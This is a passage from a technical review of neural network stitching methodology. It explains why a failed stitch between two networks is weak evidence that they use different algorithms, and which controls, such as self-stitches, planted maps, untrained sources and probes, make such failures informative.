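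To test whether damage at the first token caused a stitch to fail, researchers can replace the stitched network's activation at that position with the receiver's own and leave the other positions unchanged. If every text begins with the same marker, the receiver's activation there is constant, because a token in these language models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The replacement then adds no information about the text, so if the stitch now works, the failure came from the outlier at the first token and not from missing content.

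A stitch between language models can work despite huge activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted affine maps between models of the same family by direct matching, and the stitched models predicted the next token almost as well as the intact ones.

### New inputs and new activations

Stitched activations can differ from those the receiver normally gets by having the wrong mean, the wrong length or a missing outlier. The phrase "out of distribution", often used to explain why such a network fails, covers two different changes. In an *input shift*, the stitched network is tested on different kinds of text or images from those used to fit the stitching layer. In an *activation shift*, the stitching layer's output lies outside the receiver's usual range, which can happen even on the data used to fit the layer.

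An input shift can cause a stitch to fail even when a perfect affine map exists. Suppose source and receiver both have the activation (u, v), and u equals v in all the fitting data. The identity map is correct for every input, but a map that replaces both numbers with their average fits this data equally well. The pseudoinverse formula for direct matching gives the averaging map. On a new input with u = 1 and v = −1, that map produces (0, 0) and loses the difference between u and v.

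Kotama and colleagues encountered a similar failure. They trained a nonlinear stitching layer between RWKV and Pythia on 2,075 short sequences from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. The stitched models could answer multiple-choice questions but were much worse at predicting text from WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. Both original models had trained on a broad mixture of text, so the narrow Alpaca sample is a plausible cause.

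Researchers can test that explanation by refitting the stitching layer on text like WikiText and evaluating it on held-out articles. They also need to compare the stitched network with the intact receiver on the same articles, because some text is harder for every model. As another comparison, Kotama and colleagues sent each model's activations through the same stitching layer and back into that model. The layer recovered only about 70% of the variance on held-out Alpaca text, so part of the loss in their stitches does not come from joining two different models.

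### Stitches that succeed with unfamiliar activations

Balogh and Jelasity did the most thorough study of activation shift. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Tis), each from different random starting weights, to classify CIFAR-10 images. They took layers at the eight residual blocks of the ResNets and the twelve blocks of the transformers, and stitched every pair within each network and between networks of the same type.

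One test counted how often each similarity measure ranked the corresponding layer of another network as the most similar. It covered the two kinds of stitching and three measures that never run the receiver. Linear CKA is a form of kernel alignment, the rotation distance measures how closely the best rotation maps one set of activations onto the other, and PWCCA is a weighted average of correlations between directions in the two activation spaces.

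| Measure | ResNet-18 | ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, by accuracy | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Rotation distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task-loss matching did much worse than direct matching on the ResNets. The transformer results are weaker evidence, because even the best measure identified the right layer only about a third of the time, and neighbouring transformer layers may be hard to tell apart. The earlier test within a single network is stronger evidence against task-loss matching. Each layer should be most similar to itself in that test, and task-loss matching was the only measure that ever failed it.

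To check whether task-loss training really does produce unfamiliar activations, Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for every layer of every stitched network. The detector was itself a full-sized classifier that took the layer's activations as input. They first trained it to name the image's class, then to separate activations produced by CIFAR-like images from those produced by a large collection of unrelated images. It did this with an *energy* score computed from its class scores s_c:

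$$E=-\log\sum_c e^{s_c}.$$

Training pushed the energy down for familiar activations and up for unfamiliar ones.

They then used the *AUROC* to measure how well the energy separated stitched activations from the receiver's own. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has a higher energy than a randomly chosen activation of the receiver. A value of 0.5 means the energy separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them completely.

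After task-loss matching, most layer pairs had values near 1, indicating unfamiliar activations, yet the stitched networks were usually very accurate. Activations stayed familiar mainly when early layers were stitched to themselves or to their counterparts in another network. Some self-stitches came to produce unfamiliar activations even though their training started from the identity map. Resizing the grids wasn't the cause, because the same thing happened in a custom ResNet whose grids were all the same size.

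Direct matching gave a different pattern. When its stitches were accurate, the activations looked familiar, and when the activations looked unfamiliar, accuracy was low.

An AUROC near 1 means that two sets of activations are easy to separate, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are or whether the difference affects the receiver. Suppose the receiver's own activations at some unit are always close to +1 or −1, and its later layers depend only on the sign. A stitch that delivers +50 and −50 with the correct signs is perfectly accurate, even though those values are completely unfamiliar to the receiver. Values scattered around 0 would also be unfamiliar, but they would often have the wrong sign.

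Task-loss matching can find stitches of the first kind because it rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize unusual activations. Direct matching minimizes the distance to the receiver's own activations, so it produces unfamiliar ones only when it can't get close, and it doesn't select the remaining errors to be harmless. Under direct matching, unfamiliar activations and low accuracy probably often have a common cause in a poor fit. Balogh and Jelasity's results don't show that the unfamiliarity itself lowers accuracy.

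A high detector score therefore can't explain why a task-loss stitch failed, since successful stitches get high scores too. A better test is to add a direct-matching term to the task loss, which keeps the activations closer to the receiver's usual range, and see whether training accuracy improves. If it does, the unfamiliar activations were probably part of the problem, or the extra term helped the search in some other way. Restarting training from the improved map without the term would help separate these explanations. If accuracy stays high, the main problem was finding the map.

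Activations that are harmless on the fitting data may be harmful on new inputs, because task-loss training tests the receiver's response only on the fitting data. This may be why task-trained stitching layers handled unseen classes less well in Athanasiadis and colleagues' experiments. Balogh and Jelasity studied only image classifiers and caution that the effect may depend on the task and the model.

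## What a failure that survives every check says about algorithms

Suppose researchers have ruled out the causes described so far. They have tried several starting points and objectives and checked the normalization, and they have good reason to believe that no affine map gives a good stitch between the two layers. Three explanations remain. The source may lack *information* that the receiver needs. It may hold that information in a *format* that no affine map can convert to the receiver's. Or it may reach its answers by a different *procedure*, or sequence of steps.

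Information and format are properties of the activations at the stitch, but a procedure is a property of the whole network. The stitched network leaves out the source's later layers and the receiver's early ones. Replacing the source's later layers with a lookup table would change its procedure, yet every stitch from its early layers would score the same. A failed stitch can therefore be at most indirect evidence against a shared procedure, because it tests only the activations at one pair of layers.

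### One algorithm, one layer behind

Suppose a network takes a single number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each of its three layers applies the fold F(x) = 1 − 2|x|, which sends both 0.3 and −0.3 to 0.4. The network answers "yes" if the final number is positive. A slower network copies x in its first layer and then applies the same three folds. The two networks use the same algorithm, but the slower one is always one layer behind.

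When the slow network is stitched into the fast one after layer 2 of each, the slow network has folded once and the fast network has one fold left, so the stitching layer would have to supply the missing fold. An affine map can stretch and shift a number but can't fold it. If u is the slow network's activation, the right answer is "yes" when u lies between ¼ and ¾ or between −¾ and −¼. With one fold left, the fast network can output "yes" only on a single interval, so the best affine stitch gets 75% right. Passing it the slow network's activation after layer 3 instead, unchanged, gets 100% right.

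The reverse stitch works even at equal depth. After layer 2, the fast network has folded twice and holds a number v, while the slow network has two folds left, one too many. The affine map (v + 1)/2 makes the extra fold harmless, because F((v + 1)/2) = −v and the last fold treats v and −v alike. So a network that is ahead can feed one that is behind, but not the other way round. (If undoing a step took a curved function, both equal-depth stitches could fail.)

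Hernandez and colleagues found the same asymmetry in real networks, in the experiment mentioned earlier where backward stitches worked and forward ones did not. They trained 16 small residual networks of ten to eighteen layers on CIFAR-10, each to above 90% accuracy, and stitched every residual block of the source into every block of the receiver. They did this for all 256 ordered pairs, including those with the same architecture on both sides. They had assumed that each source layer would match one receiver layer, or a few neighbouring ones. Instead, layer i of a source with I layers stitched well into layer j of a receiver with J layers whenever

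$$\frac{j}{J}\le\frac{i}{I}.$$

For example, a source layer two-thirds of the way through worked in place of any receiver layer in the first two-thirds. The pattern held whether or not the architectures matched, and it also appeared between ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-34. Networks of the same design, trained on the same task, routinely fail to stitch forwards, so such a failure is very weak evidence that two networks use different algorithms.

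The successes in that experiment are also hard to interpret. The stitching layer may only have to pass on the class, which later layers represent more clearly. Or it may give the receiver an unusual activation that happens to produce the right answer, which Hernandez and colleagues call the *hacking* hypothesis. They reasoned that if this were happening, the output of a stitching layer trained on the task should be many orders of magnitude further from the receiver's own activation than the output of one fitted to match that activation directly. It was usually further away, but the average ratio of the two distances ranged from less than 2 to about 1,000 across their four sets of comparisons, and they drew no firm conclusion.

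### Two ways to sort a list

Two procedures can also match at some layers and not at others. Imagine two networks that sort lists of four different random numbers, one step per layer. One uses insertion sort, so after two steps the first two numbers are in order relative to each other and the last two are untouched. The other uses selection sort, which after two steps has moved the list's two smallest numbers to the front.

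| | Starting list | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 7, 2, 9, 4 | 2, 7, 9, 4 | 2, 4, 7, 9 |
| Selection sort | 7, 2, 9, 4 | 2, 4, 9, 7 | 2, 4, 7, 9 |

A stitch at the end works perfectly in both directions because both networks hold the sorted list by then. It gives no information about how they sorted it.

When the stitch is made halfway through the sort, the result depends on its direction. Selection sort's later steps rearrange only the last two places, so they turn insertion sort's half-finished list 2, 7, 9, 4 into 2, 7, 4, 9. An affine map can move places around in a fixed way, but it can't first check which numbers are smaller, and the best one gets one list in six right. In the other direction, the stitch gets every list right, because insertion sort's later steps work on any list whose first two numbers are in order, and selection sort's earlier steps always produce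 such a list.

All four numbers are present at every step here, so no information is missing. This failure comes from a difference in procedure, but the two folding networks gave the same pattern of scores even though both used the same procedure, so the scores can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

### A detail that only one network keeps

A source can also have the answer but lack something that the receiver uses to reach it. Suppose every poisonous mushroom in a data set has a green cap and a ring around its stem, and no edible one has either. The source discards colour in its first layer and takes several layers to detect the ring. The receiver ignores the ring, carries the cap colour through to its last layer and uses it there to classify the mushroom. Both classify every mushroom correctly.

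An early stitch fails because the source has already lost the cap colour and does not yet encode the presence of a ring in a form that an affine map can use. A late stitch succeeds because the source by then has a number that is +1 for a ring and −1 for no ring, and the stitching layer can write that number where the receiver normally has the cap colour.

The early failure shows that the source has dropped a detail the receiver depends on, but not that the source has lost the information needed for the answer. Nor does the late success show that the source has recovered the colour. Given a mushroom with a green cap and no ring, the receiver would classify it as poisonous, while the source and the late stitch would classify it as edible. The original data contain no such mushroom, so no stitching score on those data can show that the networks use different cues.

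### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known claim that trained networks use different algorithms for the same task concerns *modular addition*, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder, as on a clock face where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight.

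Both versions usually place the numbers 0 to 58 around a circle, so that a becomes

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59}.$$

The whole number k is the *frequency*. With k = 1, consecutive numbers sit next to each other, and other values of k put the numbers in a different order.

The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles to get (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)), which requires multiplying the inputs. The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points:

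$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The average lies on a line through the centre, and the line's direction depends only on the sum. Pizza then identifies the line using absolute values, which the usual nonlinear layers can compute easily. Both algorithms finish by comparing the result with the point on the circle for each possible answer.

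Pizza works less well when a and b are almost opposite each other, because their average is then close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues used this to tell Pizza from Clock. They defined a score that is near 0 when a network's confidence in the right answer depends on a − b and near 1 when it does not. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one of its circles at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs, against about 75% for the Clock formula.

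A stitch right after the circular embeddings would compare something the two algorithms share. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes these embeddings as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The natural place to stitch is after the inputs have been combined, where the published formulas are simple enough to work out what an affine map could do.

Take a Clock source and a Pizza receiver with the same frequency. Halving the Clock's activation and adding (½, 0) gives

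$$\frac{E_{a+b}+E_0}{2},$$

which is exactly what Pizza would compute for the inputs a + b and 0. The receiver therefore answers a + b + 0, and every answer is right.

The reverse stitch can't work nearly as well. With k = 1, the pairs (0, 0) and (29, 30) both add up to 0 mod 59, but their averages lie on opposite sides of the centre. The Clock's final comparison is linear, so if it gives two points the same answer, it gives that answer everywhere on the line between them, including at the centre. The centre can have only one answer, so for every other sum the stitch can be right on only one side, which holds at most 30 of the 59 pairs. That limits accuracy to 52%.

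Under the published formulas, an affine stitch can succeed between a Clock and a Pizza, which are different algorithms, yet fail between two Clocks. An affine map can rotate, stretch or reflect a circle, but it can't put the points in a new order. If one Clock has frequency 3 and the other 17, no affine stitch between them gets every sum right in either direction, even though both networks follow the same steps.

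Trained networks use several frequencies at once and have more nonlinear layers after the inputs are combined, so a real stitch might do better than these limits. Mismatched frequencies would still be common. Two networks that each picked three of the 29 distinct frequencies at random would have none in common 71% of the time.

Researchers also dispute whether Clock and Pizza networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates,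 and the right answer is the one on which all the frequencies agree. McCracken and colleagues compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that use the same search method but store their data differently. They also show that neurons from both kinds of network look alike once their frequencies are put on a common scale.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, concluding from a statistical analysis of hundreds of circuits that networks with uniform and with trainable attention implement the same algorithm through geometrically equivalent representations. This is harder to reconcile with Zhong and colleagues than the claim about an abstract algorithm, since two programs can use the same method and still differ in every intermediate value.

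A stitching experiment could help here if the researchers matched the frequencies first. If the representations are equivalent, trained Clock and Pizza networks should stitch well in both directions, whereas the published formulas predict problems when stitching from Pizza to Clock. Even a clear failure would not refute McCracken and colleagues' position, because they already accept that the details differ.

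None of the main stitching studies, from Lenc and Vedaldi to Athanasiadis and colleagues, joins networks already shown to use different algorithms. They vary the starting weights, the architecture, the training data, the objective or the cues the networks rely on. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but without one, nobody can say how often a difference in algorithm makes a stitch fail.

### Both directions

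Stitching A into B and B into A has four possible outcomes. Two of them are mirror images, so the table treats them as one. The examples come from the cases above, except the pair of image classifiers, which is from Bansal and colleagues.

| Outcome | Same algorithm | Different algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions succeed | two image classifiers with different starting weights | two sorting networks, stitched at the end |
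| Only one direction succeeds | a fast and a slow folding network | two sorting networks, stitched halfway |
| Both directions fail | two Clocks, frequencies 3 and 17 | a Clock with frequency 3 and a Pizza with frequency 17 |

Every outcome can occur whether the two networks use the same algorithm or different ones. Testing the second direction is still worthwhile because it narrows down the explanation. If stitching works only from A into B, A may be further along in its computation, hold more information or be the better network. If neither direction works, it is less likely that one network is just a layer behind and more likely that their formats are incompatible.

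Smith and colleagues report a one-way case with enough data for a closer look. One network was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and it relied heavily on texture. The other was trained on Stylized ImageNet, where local texture no longer predicts the class, so it had to rely more on shape. For each stitch, they used the kind of images the source network was trained on.

| Stitch before | ImageNet → Stylized | Stylized → ImageNet |
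|---|---|---|
| First block | 58.4% | 10.6% |
| Third block | 61.5% | 17.6% |
| Fifth block | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Final linear layer | 74.3% | 49.2% |
| Intact receiver | 60.2% | 76.1% |

(The intact receiver's accuracy is for ImageNet images in both columns.)

Smith and colleagues think the stitch more likely fails because the Stylized network is weaker, getting only 56.2% right on stylized images by itself, than because this shape-based network computes something the texture-based one can't use. By the earlier bound, lost information then accounts for at most 20 points of the penalty. Before the final layer, lost information could explain most of the 27-point penalty. Before the first block, the penalty is 65.5 points, and at least 45 of them must come from the search or the stitch family. Smith and colleagues did not tune the training, so the search alone may account for many of those points.

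### Successes that say little about shared computation

Smith and colleagues found that good stitches also occur between networks that compute differently, so a failed stitch does not even exclude a pair from a set of pairs that all compute alike. Besides the colour-patch experiment described earlier, they tested networks on digits whose background colour always matched the class. A network trained to recognise digits regardless of background got 97.8% right on these images, and one trained only on plain colours got 68.6%. They stitched the two in both directions before the first residual block. The colour network feeding the digit network reached 99.9%, and the digit network feeding the colour network reached 98.5%. Both penalties were therefore negative, which would usually be read as meaning that each network's early layers were better than the other's.

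In a further test, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but moved every label up by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. At later layers, the stitched network learned the shifted labels with no loss of accuracy. The stitching layer had turned the network's activation for one digit into one that the network normally classifies as another. They think such stitches succeed mainly because the source's activations fall into well-separated clusters.

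Clusters aren't always enough for a stitch to succeed. Stitching clustered random noise into the ImageNet network gave 96.6% accuracy before the third block and 100% later, but only 4.8% before the first. The early failure can't be due to missing information, because the noise identified the class equally well at every depth. It also can't be due to a different procedure in the source, because there was no source network. Whether a stitch succeeds or fails shows whether the stitching procedure found a way to control the receiver with a given set of activations, which is a much narrower question than whether two networks compute alike.

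### A stricter test

Athanasiadis and colleagues designed *invariance-aware stitching* to catch the differences that standard stitching misses. Two networks that use different cues also ignore different things. A network that uses only colour, for example, has the same activation for a red 7 and red noise, but a digit classifier does not.

For each training image x, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 steps until the source's activation is almost the same as for x. The resulting image x′ may look nothing like x. They then train the stitching layer on these generated images, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target. If they match outputs, the objective is

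$$\min_{T\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x'))),\ g(x')\big)\Big].$$

Finally, they test the stitched network on ordinary images. If the receiver responds to x′ much as it does to x, the stitching layer learns a useful map. If x′ is noise to the receiver, the targets are misleading and the map fails on ordinary images. The method works with any objective that uses the receiver's responses, including direct matching and functional latent alignment. It would not work with training on the correct labels, because that would not use the receiver's response to x′.

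In the June 2026 version of their paper, they stitched four sources into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a network with different starting weights, a network trained mostly without labels, and the source described earlier that relies on coloured pixels. Standard stitching gave high agreement with the receiver at deep layers for all four, even though the pixel-based source did barely better than chance on normal images. Under the stricter test, agreement for the pixel-based source soon fell to chance, and the other sources lost less agreement the more closely they resembled the receiver.

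With ordinary images, standard stitching made ordinary networks look compatible with *robust* ones, which were trained partly on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. The stricter test showed clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of robust networks came out as the most similar.

The stricter test can also produce false failures. Training still has to find the right map, and it didn't in the ViT-Base self-stitch mentioned earlier, which Athanasiadis and colleagues count as a failed sanity check. The generated images are also only approximate matches. When they gave one copy of a network the original images and an identical copy the generated ones, the two agreed closely on CIFAR-10 but diverged noticeably on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. They argue that this drift doesn't explain their main results, because similarity under the stricter test mostly fell steadily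 with depth. That pattern makes drift a less likely explanation, but drift could still lower individual scores.

A false failure is possible even with perfect training and exact matches. Suppose the source's activation is u and the receiver's is u + v, and the receiver outputs "yes" when its activation is positive. In real photographs, u is +1 or −1 and v is always 0, so the two activations are equal on every photograph. The source's activation doesn't depend on v, so the matching process leaves v in the generated images at its value in the initial noise, say 5. Direct matching then learns to map u to u + 5. On real photographs this gives 6 or 4, so the stitched network always outputs "yes" and performance falls to chance.

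These networks do differ, as Athanasiadis and colleagues could reply, since one responds to v and the other does not. That difference matters for questions about unusual or manipulated images, but the result is misleading if the question is whether two networks handle real photographs in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that there is no "oracle" of functional similarity to check such results against. For now, a failure under the stricter test is good evidence that the networks ignore different things, provided a self-stitch passes the same test at the same layer.

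## Controls that let a failed stitch count as evidence

A failed stitch has many possible causes, and no single control rules them all out. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which covers other evidence about model internals, argues that each rival explanation needs its own control. In the cases it describes, researchers caught the flaws with controls they had specified before seeing the data. In stitching, positive controls test whether the procedure can succeed when it should, and negative controls test whether it succeeds regardless of what the source supplies.

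### Self-stitches

The simplest positive control is a self-stitch, which connects a model's early layers to its own later layers. The identity map is then a perfect stitch, so any drop in performance comes from the stitching procedure. Training has to start away from the identity map, for example from random weights. A stitch that starts at the identity already works, so it shows only that training does no damage.

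A self-stitch with the same layer, stitch family, objective and data as the real test can expose programming errors, wrong normalization settings and poor training. It can't expose damage from resizing a grid, because a network's own grids already match. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports an even easier check on stitches between the original and fine-tuned versions of language models. When the join was at the very bottom or top, one model supplied all the layers, and the stitched network reproduced that model. This check catches little besides wiring errors.

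Mai and colleagues ran self-stitches, in which a network is stitched to itself, with the same stitching layer and two-stage training as their other stitches. After layer 6, the self-stitches got 41.5% of the satellite images right for DINOv2 and 50.5% for SigLIP2, while linear probes on the intact networks got 46.7% and 53.5%. A stitching layer that copied the activation unchanged would have matched those probes, so the procedure itself lost about five points for DINOv2 and three for SigLIP2. If a stitch between two different networks fell equally short at that layer, the procedure alone would be enough to explain the shortfall.

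At layer 22, the choice of yardstick changes the verdict:

| Stitch after layer 22 | Accuracy | Receiver's self-stitch | Source's self-stitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2 | 71.8% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| DINOv2 → CLIP | 71.9% | 60.7% | 69.9% |
| SigLIP2 → CLIP | 71.9% | 60.7% | 68.9% |
| CLIP → DINOv2 | 64.0% | 69.9% | 60.7% |
| CLIP → SigLIP2 | 62.9% | 68.9% | 60.7% |

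(CLIP is an older network trained on pictures paired with text.)

All six stitches beat the linear probes on the intact networks, so none of them failed by that standard. But a self-stitch is a fairer comparison because it has the same extra trained layer as the stitch. The two stitches with CLIP as the source score about six points below the receiver's self-stitch. Mai and colleagues suggest that CLIP, the weaker network on this task, discards details that a stronger receiver can't recover. CLIP's low score when stitched to itself fits that explanation, as does the success of the stitches into CLIP.

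Rai and Ganguly (2026) also used both self-stitches in *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*. They stitched two networks that judge whether a jet, a spray of particles, came from a top quark. ParT reads every particle. Lund-ParT has the same architecture but reads a summary that omits most of the jet's radiation. The threshold is set so that the network accepts half of the top-quark jets, and the score, *background rejection*, is the total number of ordinary jets divided by the number it wrongly accepts.

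Stitching ParT into Lund-ParT after the first block gave a rejection of about 59, less than half of the intact receiver's 136. Lund-ParT stitched to itself reached about 120, so the receiver still works well with a stitch in it. But ParT stitched to itself fell from 291 to about 84, so most of the loss from ParT's activations occurred even when they went back into ParT. The stitch compresses the whole jet into one vector because the two networks' sequences have different lengths, and this evidently degrades ParT's early activations. After block 5, stitching ParT into Lund-ParT gave about 266, nearly twice the intact receiver's score.

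Rai and Ganguly argue that the performance lost to this compression cancels out when they compare a stitch with a self-stitch of the same source at the same depth. It may not cancel exactly, because the two receivers may differ in how well they handle a single vector.

### Planted maps

The identity map is an unusually convenient answer because it neither mixes nor rescales anything. A *planted map* keeps the answer known but makes it harder to find. Researchers take the receiver's own activation b, scramble it with an invertible matrix M and a constant vector c, and use the result a as the source activation:

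$$a=Mb+c,\qquad T(a)=M^{-1}(a-c)=b .$$

The stitching layer T on the right has a penalty of exactly zero. The stitch family contains T and no information is missing, so if the stitch fails, the cause is training.

How hard the map is to find depends on M. Suppose the receiver's activation varies equally in every direction and researchers train the stitching layer by direct matching with plain gradient descent. If M stretches one direction 10 times as much as another, the loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first. The step size has to be small enough for the steep direction, so each step removes only about 1% of the remaining error in the shallow one, and after 500 steps less than 1% of the error is left. If M stretches one direction 1,000 times as much as another, the curvature differs by a factor of a million, and about 37% of the error in the shallow direction remains after a million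 steps. Better optimizers usually narrow this difference, but a procedure that passes with the first matrix could still fail with the second.

For the same reason, passing a self-stitch doesn't show that training would find the map between two different networks. The control is more informative if it is about as hard as the real problem. If both layers have the same width, researchers can choose

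$$M=\Sigma_f^{1/2}\,R\,\Sigma_g^{-1/2},$$

where Σ_f and Σ_g are the covariance matrices of the source's and receiver's activations and R is a random rotation. The scrambled activations then have the same covariance as the source's real ones, and therefore the same steep and shallow directions for direct matching. Adding noise would imitate the part of the receiver's activation that the source can't predict.

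Even a well-matched planted map can't rule out a family gap, where the real map lies outside the family. The real task loss may also have local minima that the planted problem lacks. Direct matching by formula recovers a noiseless planted map immediately, so the control is mainly useful for stitching layers trained step by step.

### Two training runs that differ only in seed

A more realistic positive control is to train the receiver again with a different random seed and stitch the two resulting models together. As in the real test, no one knows the right map in advance, and the models match only approximately. If these stitches succeed, ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain a failure in the real test.

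Bansal and colleagues stitched a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with labels to one that had learned its features without labels, in both directions. They compared the penalties with the penalty for stitching two labelled networks with different starting weights, and found them in the same range. By this test, changing the training method made no more difference than changing the starting weights.

If two seeds fail to stitch, the result is ambiguous, because networks trained with the same recipe can really differ, as the two Clock networks with different frequencies do. A successful stitch between seeds is also a limited control, because the seeds share their architecture, width and training data. A language model that stitches to another seed may still fail to stitch to a model twice as wide, for reasons unrelated to how either model works. Running seed pairs for both networks in the test helps,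 but it requires two more training runs, which is expensive for large models.

### Sources that ought to fail

A network with the source's architecture but random weights is a simple negative control. Researchers substitute it for the source and train the stitching layer as usual. If the stitched network still does well, the stitching layer and the receiver can do the task without anything the source learned.

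Bansal and colleagues found that stitching from an untrained source carried a high penalty at later layers but a low one at early layers. Random early layers still pass on much of the image, so a good early stitch is weak evidence of shared learning, though not necessarily a sign of a faulty procedure. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the receiver's later layers instead of freezing them, the results could fail to distinguish a trained source from an untrained one.

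The receiver's score with an untrained source is the baseline for judging a failed stitch. If the receiver gets 30% right with the trained source and 29% with the untrained one, it gains almost nothing from the source's training. If it gets only 12% right with the untrained source, the failure is partial, because some of the information the source learned reaches the receiver. The comparison can't show why the rest of that information doesn't.

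Shuffling input pairs tests whether the stitching layer uses the source at all. For direct matching, researchers pair the source's activation for one input with the receiver's activation for another, fit the map, and test it on correctly paired data. For task-loss matching, they shuffle the labels. With enough data, the best affine map for shuffled pairs outputs the receiver's average activation regardless of the source. With too little data, the map can overfit and appear to work on the shuffled pairs.

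*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses a related control within single language models. Replacing activations with ones from the matching item restored at least nearly all of the effect under study, while activations from randomly chosen other items had a negative effect on average. So the result depended on what the inserted activations contained, not on inserting them.

Researchers can also shuffle inputs only within each class, for example by pairing one cat photograph with another. If a stitch trained on these pairs does as well as one trained on correct pairs, the stitching layer may be passing on little more than the class.

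A trained source that is known to lack information is a more demanding test than an untrained network, because the difference to detect is more realistic. Lund-ParT is such a source, since its input leaves out most of the jet. When Rai and Ganguly stitched it into ParT, rejection stayed between 128 and 136 at every depth, far below ParT's own 291. Lund-ParT's own later layers did no better with the same activations, so the low rejection wasn't due to ParT's layers failing to use information that was present. After Rai and Ganguly restored the omitted part of the input, Lund-ParT's rejection rose to 248, which closed 72% of the gap to ParT. These results show that the procedure can detect a realistic difference.

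### Widening the stitch family step by step

If every affine stitch fails while the positive controls pass, the family may be too narrow. Researchers can widen it in small steps and train each new stitching layer twice, once with the source under test and once with an untrained source. Suppose they get these accuracies:

| Stitching layer | Source under test | Untrained source |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 35% | 20% |
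| Affine, with neighbouring positions | 36% | 22% |
| 64 hidden units | 82% | 25% |
| 4,096 hidden units | 88% | 79% |

Adding 64 hidden units to the stitching layer improves the test source by 46 points and the untrained source by 3. The test source therefore holds useful information that a small nonlinear map can convert, and most of the original penalty was family gap. In the last row, the stitching layer is powerful enough to do most of the task from random features. If the test source had improved only there, the improvement would be weak evidence about the two networks.

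Mai and colleagues observed such a jump when they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 after layer 2. Accuracy was 26.1% with a linear stitching layer and 51.7% with their two-layer network. After layer 6, the same change raised accuracy only from 54.3% to 55.8%. Without an untrained source for comparison, the improvement at layer 2 could mean that the format was nonlinear or that the stitching layer did part of the task.

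They also tried a stitching layer that could mix information between tokens and considered it the most flexible of the three. It scored only 67.3% after layer 22, below the linear layer's 69.6%. When each family of stitching layers contains the previous one, the best achievable training loss can't get worse, so a higher training loss in a wider family means training fell short. Each family therefore needs its own positive control. For example, a 3×3 convolution should be able to undo a planted one-place shift of the grid, but a 1×1 convolution should not.

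The gap between the curves measures more than shared format. A trained source usually makes the class easier to read, so even a small nonlinear layer may be doing the task itself. Tests on new kinds of input can help expose this, and so can a source trained on unrelated labels, because it has learned features but not the ones the task needs.

### Other layers, other objectives and a probe

Stitching every layer of one network to every layer of the other, in both directions, tests whether the original failure came from a poor choice of layers. For two 24-layer networks, this takes 1,152 stitches. Direct matching can serve as a first pass because it takes little compute.

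*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reports a full grid of stitches from an image generator into CLIP. When CLIP took over within its first four blocks, a retrieval score stayed close to 49 out of 100. When it took over later, the score dropped below 5, and further training didn't restore it. Testing only a single stitch into a middle block would have suggested that the two models were almost totally incompatible. The direct-matching error clearly showed which region was bad, but not which pair was best within the good region.

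A large grid also gives the procedure hundreds of chances to succeed, and task-loss matching often joins layers that are far apart, so the same grid should be run with an untrained source as a control. Even if every stitch fails, the grid can't rule out that one receiver layer combines information from several source layers, because each stitch uses only one source layer.

Repeating the test with several objectives guards against failures specific to one of them. The objectives should differ enough to fail for different reasons, as direct matching, final-feature matching and the task loss do. Csiszárik and colleagues found that switching between the true labels and the receiver's outputs adds less. Researchers should choose the best objective on validation data and report its score on separate test data. If all the objectives fail, the cause may still be something they share, such as the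 stitch family or too small a training set.

A *nonlinear probe*, a small network that predicts a chosen variable directly from the source's activation, tests whether the source has information that the stitching layer can't deliver. If the intact source already does the task well, probing for the task's answer adds little. The probe should instead predict something else that the receiver relies on, such as the cap colour in the mushroom example.

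If the probe finds the colour on held-out data, the source still contains it, and the problem is in the format or the training. If the probe fails, the colour may be missing or the probe may be too weak. Running the same probe on the receiver, where the colour is known to be present, helps to tell these apart, but not conclusively, because the source may hold the colour in a more complicated form.

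### Choosing the family by calibration

Researchers can choose the family of maps that joins systems they already accept as alike, instead of starting with affine maps by convention. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) propose this for comparing neural networks with brains. They look for the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's brain responses to another's as accurately as possible, then use the same set to map between brains and models.

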